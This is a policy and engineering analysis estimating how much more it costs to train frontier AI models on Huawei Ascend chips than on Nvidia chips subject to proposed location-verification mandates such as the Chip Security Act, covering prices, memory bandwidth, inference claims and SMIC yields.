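# The cost penalty of training frontier AI models on Huawei Ascend and other chips outside governance mandates

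## Covered chips, uncovered chips and the argument that rests on the gap between them

Companies train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised data-centre processors, known as AI chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but smugglers still get some of them there. Legislators and researchers have therefore proposed that the chips carry a governance mechanism, a hardware or software feature that lets a regulator check where a chip is or what its owner is doing with it.

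A covered chip is one that a law or rule requires to carry a governance mechanism, and an uncovered chip is one that can be used for training but is not subject to such a requirement. Developers can avoid the requirement by training on uncovered chips. The main candidates are Chinese, and the best known are Huawei's Ascend chips. The case for the mechanisms depends a good deal on how much switching costs, because if switching is cheap, the requirement binds only developers who were willing to comply anyway.

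### What is in an AI chip

The processor itself is a piece of silicon, called a die, that mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Its work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (word fragment) it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the model, and in about four more operations on the way back, when training works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

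Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still used as a standard for comparison, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. No large training run gets near that peak. At 40% of peak, training the example model takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 17 days on 10,000 chips.

Peak speed depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Each halving of the bits halves the data to be moved and, on chips that support the shorter format, roughly doubles the operations per second. It also reduces precision, and FP4 can represent only sixteen distinct values. BF16 is the safe choice for training, FP8 works with care, and FP4 is more common in running finished models. Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's BF16 speed can therefore overstate the gap between them by a factor of about four if the developer would use BF16 to train on either chip.

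Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and feed it data. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Capacity also matters, because a standard training set-up keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself and the records used to update it. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the combined memory of about 200 H100s, plus space for intermediate results. The chips must also exchange data constantly, so the speed of the links between them limits how well a large group works together.

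These demands differ between the stages of training. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from text, usually as one tightly synchronised job across the whole cluster. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that score well. Producing these attempts depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, and separate groups of chips can do it with less coordination, so a chip poorly suited to pre-training may be tolerable for much of post-training.

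### What the mechanisms do

Location verification works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A chip in Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so it needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there and would fail a test that requires an answer within five. The test locates whatever holds the key, so an owner who could extract the key and leave it in Singapore would defeat the test.

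Attestation is a signed record, produced by the chip, of its identity, its firmware and perhaps its configuration. With on-chip licensing, the chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which is a signed file that expires, so a regulator can stop the chip by not renewing the licence. Licensing gives a regulator control over the chip, while the first two mechanisms give only information. A developer with something to hide has far more reason to escape licensing than the first mechanism, and this difference matters for the one mandate that is close to becoming law.

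### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, among the cosponsors. The original text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Later versions allow more time and set looser requirements. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered to the House's annual defence bill in June, allows a year. By then, any covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern.

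That phrase covers much more than a feature on a chip. The amendment lists periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations (paperwork, not cryptographic) by an American company or another reliable entity that it can account for all its chips, location checks by timed signals, and anything else the Secretary finds convincing. Commerce chooses among them. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that similar wording in the March committee text does not call for surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection looks sound to the extent that Commerce relies on audits. Rehman also calculates that the deadlines for stronger mechanisms total four years in the worst case, with two years for an assessment and up to two more for a rule.

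The June text also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Act therefore does not require on-chip licensing.

The definition covers chips under certain entries in the US export-control list, chiefly number 3A090, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Entry 3A090 sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is roughly peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doubling the speed by halving the bits therefore leaves the score unchanged. The H100 scores about 15,800, and the main threshold in the 2023 version of the rule was 4,800. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt. Oddly, an Ascend processor could count as a "covered integrated circuit product" under this definition,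 and the text refers to foreign products of that class to which its requirements do not apply. The cost depends on whether a chip is actually subject to a requirement, and in that sense the Ascend is uncovered.

As of early December 2026 the Act is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Since the committee vote, the Act's route has been the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) relayed reports that the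 Senate would add the Act and two other chip bills to its version. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later the chip bills were still only under consideration for the Senate text.

Most recently, on 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the first time for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays Politico. Committee members want the bills in the final defense package. The item does not name them, but the Chip Security Act is very probably one. If that act passes this month in its recent form, its first requirements would take effect by about December 2027.

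The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the tracking mandates in March, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said privately, but never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

### Where uncovered chips come from

Chinese chipmakers are the obvious source of uncovered chips. Huawei is the largest, and others include Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Kunlunxin (which grew out of Baidu) and Moore Threads. American law has some formal authority over their chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips risks breaching US export rules, because American technology probably went into making them. The draft *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would have let the Commerce Secretary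 explicitly extend export rules to foreign chips through a Foreign Direct Product Rule. The June 2026 version has no such clause and refers only to existing export-control powers. None of this gives the US government a practical way to make a Chinese company put a location check in a chip that it designs, makes and sells in China.

Nvidia chips sold before a mandate are a second source of uncovered chips. The Act applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so a chip already in a foreign data centre is not covered unless it is moved to another country or resold, even domestically. The stock of these chips is large and will grow until the rule takes effect, perhaps faster if buyers hurry to beat the deadline. After that it can only shrink and age. A later rule could also cover these chips, because a timing check can run in firmware, which a vendor can add to old chips if the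 rule requires it.

Consumer graphics cards are not covered because products outside the data-centre market are exempt, and many also fall below the performance threshold. They are plentiful and compute quickly, but they lack the memory and connections that large training runs need. Nvidia's top consumer card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and no fast direct link to other cards. Holding the trillion-parameter model above would take 500 of them, exchanging data over slow connections. The cards are suitable for fine-tuning and small models but poorly suited to frontier pre-training.

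The June text explicitly excludes chips that never leave the United States, so an American laboratory training there can use Nvidia's best hardware with no mechanism and no penalty. A foreign developer may be able to rent the same machines over the internet, which a location check would not detect because the chips have not moved.

Of all these, only Chinese accelerators are both still in production and beyond the mandate's reach. Nobody can make more pre-mandate chips, and the exemptions for consumer cards and for chips on American soil are drafting choices that Congress could reverse. The long-run cost of avoiding a mandate therefore depends mostly on Chinese hardware.

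### The cost penalty

The cost penalty is the cost of a unit of useful training computation on the best uncovered chip an actor can get, divided by its cost on the best covered chip that actor can get. "Best" means cheapest per unit of useful computation, which need not be the fastest chip. "Useful" means arithmetic that goes into the model, so that waiting, failures and repeated work count against a chip:

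cost per useful FLOP = hourly cost of the chip ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of the peak that does useful work)

The hourly cost has to include the chip's share of servers, networking and electricity. Suppose, with invented figures, that an uncovered chip costs half as much per hour as a covered one, has a third of its peak speed, and reaches three quarters of its utilization, the share of peak speed actually used. The penalty is 0.5 ÷ (1/3 × 3/4) = 2, so the developer pays twice as much for the same training. A penalty of 1 means that training costs the same on either chip. The ratio doesn't account for limited supply, such as when a developer needs 100,000 chips and can find only 20,000.

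The phrase "that actor can get" in the definition makes the baseline depend on the buyer. For a company in Europe or the Gulf with permission to buy Nvidia's GB300 at list price, that chip, a server chip of the Blackwell generation, is the right baseline. Chinese laboratories were already barred from buying Nvidia's best chips, but the Trump administration has allowed sales of the older H200 to China, as Chow mentions. The H200 is the baseline for a Chinese laboratory that can actually obtain it under licence.

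| Developer | Best covered chip it can get | Best uncovered alternative | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory training at home | None needed | Nvidia's best, on US soil | No penalty from the Act |
| Company in an approved country | GB300 or similar at list price | Chinese accelerator, or older Nvidia stock | A penalty due wholly to the mandate |
| Chinese laboratory buying under licence | H200 | Chinese accelerator | The mandate's penalty, without the gap between H200 and GB300 |
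| Chinese laboratory relying on smugglers | None, if the mechanism works | Chinese accelerator, or Nvidia chips smuggled earlier | The value of the smuggling that the mandate stops |

For a Chinese laboratory, the cost gap between an Ascend chip and a GB300 combines the effect of export controls with the cost of avoiding the mandate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a unit of training costs 1 on a GB300 at list price, 1.5 on an H200 and 3 on an Ascend. Export controls account for a factor of 1.5 in the threefold gap, which the laboratory pays with or without a mandate. The remaining factor of 2 comes from choosing an uncovered Ascend over a covered H200, and only that part can discourage the laboratory from avoiding the mechanism.

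The cost gap plays a different role for a buyer of smuggled chips. Suppose it now pays 1.3 per unit using GB300s, including the smuggler's margin. If the mechanism works, the buyer loses those chips and is left with the Ascend at 3, so its costs rise to about 2.3 times their current level. It did not choose the Ascend to escape a location check, and it has no offer of a covered chip to switch back to. In this case the mandate enforces the export controls, as its sponsors say they want, and the high cost of Chinese chips measures the harm to the buyer rather than a deterrent to leaving covered chips.

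### The argument to be tested

Supporters of a mandate can answer the worry about escape with an argument from cost. It has four premises:

1. To avoid the mechanism, a developer has to use uncovered chips.
2. Uncovered chips cost much more per unit of training.
3. The extra cost exceeds what avoiding the mechanism is worth to the developer.
4. The developer cannot bring that cost down.

If all four hold, a capable developer that has the choice will stay with covered chips.

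The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a developer could also tamper with covered chips or rent them somewhere they are allowed to be. Huizenga's June text allows for tampering and orders Commerce to estimate what it would cost to disable or circumvent the mechanisms at scale. That cost is the largest penalty anyone would pay to use uncovered chips instead. If defeating the mechanisms adds 10% to the cost of a covered chip, no one will double their costs to avoid them by buying Ascends.

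The second premise concerns engineering and accounts, and public evidence can go a long way towards settling it. The relevant factors are price, memory, supply, power and the behaviour of large clusters, some of which support the premise while others weaken it. The third premise depends on how much a particular developer values escaping the mandates, which no data sheet shows, and on how much of its budget goes on computation. An honest company abroad gains almost nothing by hiding where its chips are, but a laboratory that wants to conceal a training run may gain a lot and could accept even a large penalty.

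The fourth premise is a forecast, and a mandate might help make it false by sending customers to Huawei. The June amendment partly provides for this. It requires Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are, and it allows a waiver of the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, run against national security, and leave a sufficient volume of uncovered foreign chips that other export-control powers have failed to address. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before using the waiver.

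## Price per unit of computation and of memory bandwidth

The simplest way to test the second premise, that chips outside the mandates cost much more per unit of training, is to divide each chip's speed by its price. The result depends on the number format and on which Ascend chip the developer buys, and it changed during 2026 as Chinese prices rose.

### Specifications

The speeds below are dense speeds, at which the chip carries out every multiplication, in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ FLOP per second). Nvidia often advertises sparse speeds, up to twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip zeros that fall in a fixed pattern. The dollar prices of Ascend chips assume 6.71 yuan to the dollar, the rate Reuters used in September 2026.

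| Chip | First shipped | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.78 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | $16,400 (reported) |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | about 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | $11,900 (reported) |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | about 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | $37,300 (reported quote); $20,000 (assumed) |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.3 | $44,000 (original retail) |
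| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 | no public list price |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | $40,000 (assumed) |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | no public list price |

The FP8 and FP4 speeds of the 950 chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute dies but different memory. Their BF16 speed of about 0.5 PFLOPS is an inference from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), which calculates that 4.5 to 5.1 of them match one Nvidia Blackwell chip at full precision. This is half their FP8 speed, as one would expect.

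Tom's Hardware lists the 910C at up to 0.8 PFLOPS. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis lists 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 chips, or about 0.78 per chip. The B300 figures are NVIDIA's figures for an eight-chip server divided by eight, with sparse speeds also halved to get dense speeds. The GB300, the same chip in NVIDIA's 72-chip rack, is rated about a tenth faster. Rubin's speeds, from Wccftech, are for training; it reaches 50 PFLOPS at FP4 when running finished models.

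A developer who trains in BF16 gets about 50% more arithmetic per second from the 910C than from the 950 chips that replaced it. Huawei cut the 950's silicon area by about 40%, probably so that more of the dies would work, and gained speed mainly by adding support for shorter number formats.

The cards customers receive may also fall short of the specifications in the table. Tom's Hardware reports that the Atlas 350, Huawei's card for the 950PR, delivers 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4 instead of 2, with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory and cache. Some are probably only for testing. Huawei sells the rest as lesser models because only a fraction of its dies and memory stacks meet the target.

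### Prices

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which it says is reasonable in the absence of an authoritative price. That now looks much too low. Two people told Reuters in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. This implies that the July quotes were already between about $25,000 and $31,000.

AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) gives a much lower price. It estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 950DTs would cost $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At the price Reuters reports, the same order would cost about $6 billion. A buyer that large would surely get a discount, but 57% seems a lot for a chip in short supply, so I expect the true price to be nearer Reuters's figure.

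The older chips have also become more expensive. According to Reuters, the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Huawei had originally planned to charge around 50,000 yuan for the 950PR, according to an earlier Reuters story in The Standard. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) attributes the increases to the worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

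Nvidia's prices are also uncertain. Epoch AI's $40,000 for a B300 is a round figure for the chip alone. eSaitech's *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU Servers*, a seller's page, lists complete eight-chip servers from $460,000, or $57,500 per chip including its share of the processors, memory and chassis. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that server makers have told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases on systems shipped from early 2027. If the B300's price rose by 15% and Ascend prices did not change, every cost ratio below would fall by 13%.

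### Computation per dollar

With Epoch AI's assumed prices, the division at FP4 goes as follows:

- B300: 13.5 PFLOPS ÷ $40,000 = 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar (a TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS)
- 950DT: 2 PFLOPS ÷ $20,000 = 0.10 TFLOPS per dollar

The B300 therefore gives about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar. The two chips give the same memory bandwidth per dollar, since 8 TB/s for $40,000 and 4 TB/s for $20,000 both come to 0.2 GB/s.

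Most training uses FP8 or BF16, where the gap is smaller than at FP4. At FP8, the B300 gives 0.113 TFLOPS per dollar and the 950DT gives 0.05, a ratio of 2.25. Both chips run half as fast at BF16, so the ratio stays the same. The FP4 ratio is higher because the B300 runs three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, while the 950DT runs only twice as fast.

The next table compares each Ascend chip with a B300 priced at $40,000. Each entry is the Ascend's cost per unit of peak computation or memory bandwidth, divided by the B300's.

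| Ascend and price | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C at $16,400 | 1.2 | not supported | not supported | 1.0 |
| 950PR at $11,900 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 950DT at $20,000 (assumed) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 950DT at $37,300 (quoted) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

At the quoted price, the 950DT is the worst value of the three on every measure, including bandwidth, its selling point. The best uncovered chip determines the cost penalty, and on these figures that chip is the 910C for BF16 and the 950PR for FP8. Their ratios of 1.2 and 1.3 are far below the "much more" required for the second premise to hold. If the 950PR performs only as well as the Atlas 350 card, its FP8 ratio rises to about 1.7.

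The number format can matter more than the price. A developer that has learned to train reliably in FP8 can use it on a B300 but has to return to BF16 on a 910C, which raises its costs by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.2.

Servers and networking widen the gap for cheaper chips, because a developer needs more of those chips. If each Ascend needs another $10,000 of surrounding equipment, which is a guess, and the B300 costs $57,500 with its server, the 950PR's ratio at FP8 rises from 1.3 to 1.7. The 950DT's ratio falls from 4.2 to 3.7, because the extra $10,000 raises its cost by a smaller percentage than the server raises the B300's.

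For a Chinese laboratory with a licence to buy the H200, the baseline is much weaker. The H200 beats the 910C on BF16 arithmetic per dollar only if it costs less than about $21,000, and beats the 950PR at FP8 only below about $24,000. These prices are roughly half what an H100 cost when it was new. Above them, the penalty on paper is less than 1, and the H200 is preferable only for its memory, software or performance in a cluster.

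For a company that can buy Nvidia's best chips, Rubin would increase the 950PR's cost disadvantage at FP8. Even at twice the B300's price, Rubin would nearly halve the cost of FP8 arithmetic, raising the 950PR's ratio from 1.3 to 2.6. At BF16, Rubin is less than twice as fast as the B300, so it would be slightly worse value at that price.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found similar near-parity on paper between two chips released in 2022, Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The 910B had 0.376 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and cost about $16,000, while the H100 had 0.989 PFLOPS and cost about $44,000. Both came to about 22 GFLOPS (billions of FLOP per second) per dollar. Blablová and Rahman add that the 910B's slower memory and chip-to-chip links made it less usable for large modern workloads. Over 90% of the 130 language models in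 their data from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Developers did not switch despite the equal price-performance, although Huawei also made far fewer chips than they would have needed.

### When bandwidth sets the speed

A chip can only do arithmetic on data that it has fetched from memory. The roofline model, a standard tool in chip engineering, shows whether arithmetic or fetching limits a given task:

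speed reached = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

The two limits meet at the chip's balance point, which is its peak speed divided by its bandwidth. A task that does fewer operations per byte than this leaves arithmetic units idle, and a task that does more leaves bandwidth unused. For the 950DT at FP8, the balance point is 10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹²), or 250 operations per byte.

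| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 310 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Ascend 950DT | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 280 | 560 | 1,690 |

The 950DT has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the B300, while the 950PR's ratio is close to the B300's except at FP4. The B300's lead over the 950DT is therefore smallest in tasks that do little arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. At FP8 and 100 operations per byte, the 950DT reaches 0.4 PFLOPS and the B300 0.8, so the B300 is twice as fast. At 400 operations per byte, the 950DT is at its peak of 1 PFLOPS, while the B300 reaches 3.2. Above about 560 operations per byte, both chips run at their peaks and the B300 is 4.5 times as fast.

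Pre-training is at the high end because most of its work is multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers, and each number fetched is used in thousands of operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows in BF16 takes 2 × 8,192³ operations and moves three matrices of 8,192² numbers at two bytes each. That is about 2,700 operations per byte, far above any balance point in the table. Some parts of training do much less arithmetic per byte, such as updating the parameters and parts of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. But they take up a small enough share of the time that peak speed matters most.

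Text generation performs few operations per byte fetched, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each one. At FP8, a parameter occupies one byte and is used in two operations, so serving a single user means two operations per byte. Serving many users together raises that ratio, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them. In this simplified model, the 950DT reaches its balance point with 125 users and the B300 with about 280.

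Two features of current models keep generation below that point for longer. First, the chip must fetch a separate conversation history for each user. Second, most large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Cunningham notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Each expert therefore handles one token in 56 on average, so using its parameters 125 times takes a batch of about 7,000 tokens.

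Reinforcement learning involves both generating possible answers, known as rollouts, and updating the model. Cunningham says that rollouts now take most of the time and updates much less. Rollouts suit the 950DT for the same reasons as ordinary text generation. However, no customer is waiting for them, so a developer can run larger batches and generate each answer more slowly. This raises the operations per byte and restores some of the B300's advantage. The updates resemble pre-training.

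At the quoted price for the 950DT, its cost ratio to the B300 at FP8 ranges from 1.9 for work limited by memory bandwidth to 4.2 for work limited by arithmetic. At Epoch AI's assumed price, it ranges from 1.0 to 2.25. The 950PR's ratio changes little, from 1.5 to 1.3, because the chip is about equally far behind the B300 in bandwidth and arithmetic.

### Four Ascends for one Nvidia chip

In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question-and-answer session with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio and arrived at three ranges, depending on the task. The cost ratios below are these ranges multiplied by the price of a 950DT and divided by $40,000.

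| What is compared | Ascends per Nvidia chip | Cost ratio at $20,000 | Cost ratio at $37,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Raw computation and delivered inference | 3–5 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.8–4.7 |
| Delivered frontier training | 8–10 | 4–5 | 7.5–9.3 |

The first range follows directly from the data sheets, but the second is less certain. Cunningham's own model puts the GB300 at 2.9 to 3.3 times the 950DT in inference, which supports Liang. A second check compares the measured output of a GB300 rack, about 79 billion tokens a day from 72 chips, with an estimated 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day from 16,000 Ascends. By this measure, one GB300 matches 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends, which is a little worse for Huawei than the published range. The rack test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia, so the comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage.

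The training range is also a modelled estimate. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's, which 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in about five. The GB300's peak BF16 speed is five times as high, which explains most of that tenfold gap. The remaining factor of two comes from utilisation, which the figures imply is about 23% of peak for the Ascends and 44% for Nvidia. The Ascend estimate allows for failures and restarts, but the Nvidia one may not, since Cunningham describes it as theoretical. The range of eight to ten could therefore be somewhat too high.

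Liang's ratio is thus reasonable for planning inference but too favorable to Huawei for pre-training. It also has to be combined with chip prices to give a cost ratio. Cunningham applies the training range to the 910C as well, which gives a cost ratio of 3.3 to 4.1 at $16,400 per chip, less than half the 950DT's. If the range also held for the 950PR, which has the same compute dies as the 950DT but slower memory, the ratio would be 2.4 to 3. For the chips alone, a pre-training cost ratio between 2.5 and 4 therefore seems more plausible than the 1.2 based on the data sheets or the 9 for the newest Ascend.

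### MiniMax's M4 on the 950DT

The most striking recent claim for Huawei's hardware concerns inference. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax released M4, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active per token. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) gives the same parameter counts.

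*全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a Xinhua article on the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, reports that each 950DT generates 1,589 tokens per second with MiniMax M4 while giving every user 100 tokens per second. According to the article, this is about three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on a GB300, although the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13% of its computing speed. Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, describes the claim more modestly, as matching rival models on the GB300.

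Either way, the comparison changes both the model and the chip. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1, activates 104 billion parameters per token, more than 1.5 times as many as M4. MiniMax also designed M4 to fetch very little data. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said only about 0.2% of the data enters the attention calculation and the system uses solid-state drives directly in computation. A fair test of the chips would run M4 on both. Based on bandwidth, the GB300 should then be about twice as fast as the 950DT.

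The roofline model explains why the result is possible. At 1,589 tokens per second and two operations per active parameter, the chip performs about 0.21 PFLOPS, or a fifth of its FP8 peak. Most of its arithmetic capacity is idle, so a GB300's much greater arithmetic speed would help little.

Training M4 would use that speed. Each token takes six operations per active parameter, or about 4 × 10¹¹ operations. At its full FP8 peak, which no chip sustains, a 950DT could train on at most 2,500 tokens per second, against about 11,400 for a B300. M4's small number of active parameters makes training cheaper on both chips but leaves the ratio between their speeds at 4.5.

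The result does matter for post-training. The Xinhua article says that M4's throughput lets MiniMax do large-scale reinforcement learning cheaply, which is plausible for the rollouts. Yan gave M4 as a whole only 50 points out of 100, and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

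## Yield, memory supply and how many chips exist

Yan's complaint about limited computing power was about quantity, which the cost penalty doesn't measure. The supply ceiling is the number of uncovered chips that exist, or that factories can make in a given period, however much buyers offer. A shortage also raises prices, as it did for Ascends this year, so a low ceiling can be mistaken for a high cost penalty. A developer facing a threefold penalty can pay three times as much, but no offer made in December will double the number of Ascends that Huawei finishes by New Year. A buyer who outbids the others gets chips that would have gone to them, so the ceiling may not stop one rich or favoured developer even though it limits the industry as a whole.

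Output could run short of either working processor dies or the memory that sits beside them.

### Why large dies fail more often

A chip factory prints many dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and then cuts it up. Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work well enough to sell. Dust and printing errors land on the wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. If a single defect ruins a die and defects fall independently, then

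yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die.

Epoch AI uses the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, the defect density D is −ln(0.7) ÷ 137, or about 0.0026 per mm², which is one defect per 384 mm². An 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece, would then have 2.1 defects on average, and only 12% of such dies would work.

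The same defect density shows why Huawei changed its design. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², and the 950 has two of about 400 mm²:

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies | Two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

A wafer therefore produces about 3.5 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 is slower at BF16, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice as much BF16 compute as a wafer of 910Cs. The two dies in a chip don't have to come from neighbouring spots on the wafer, so Huawei can test them first and package only good ones. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes small dies and advanced packaging as how China compensates for its less advanced factories.

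These yields are only illustrative. The 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, and real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than the formula predicts. Makers also use damaged dies by switching off the faulty cores, as Huawei probably does for its lesser 950 models. If the cores that can be switched off fill 70% of a die and the design can work without one of them, both of which are guesses, then a die with a single defect in that area is still usable. This raises the yield from 18% to 39% for the larger die and from 35% to 61% for the smaller one.

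### What SMIC's yields do to cost

SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies), is the main manufacturer of the 950's dies. Public figures for its yields are second-hand, and most are old. An early report put the yield of the 910B, the single-die predecessor of the 910C, at about 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted that figure, arguing that nobody could afford to make chips at that rate. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C, with a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Morgan Stanley later forecast a 30% yield for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports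 that four in five dies for Cambricon, a rival designer, miss their specification.

It is unclear how many 910C dies SMIC made. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained, in violation of export controls, more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all the dies in the 910B and 910C.

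The 950 uses a newer SMIC process called N+3, and there is no good public figure for its yield. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone processor made on N+3 for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* They found that it packs transistors as densely as TSMC's N6, an older process of the same class, but doesn't match N6's maturity or cost. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced printing machines, so it must print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass adds expense and another chance of error.

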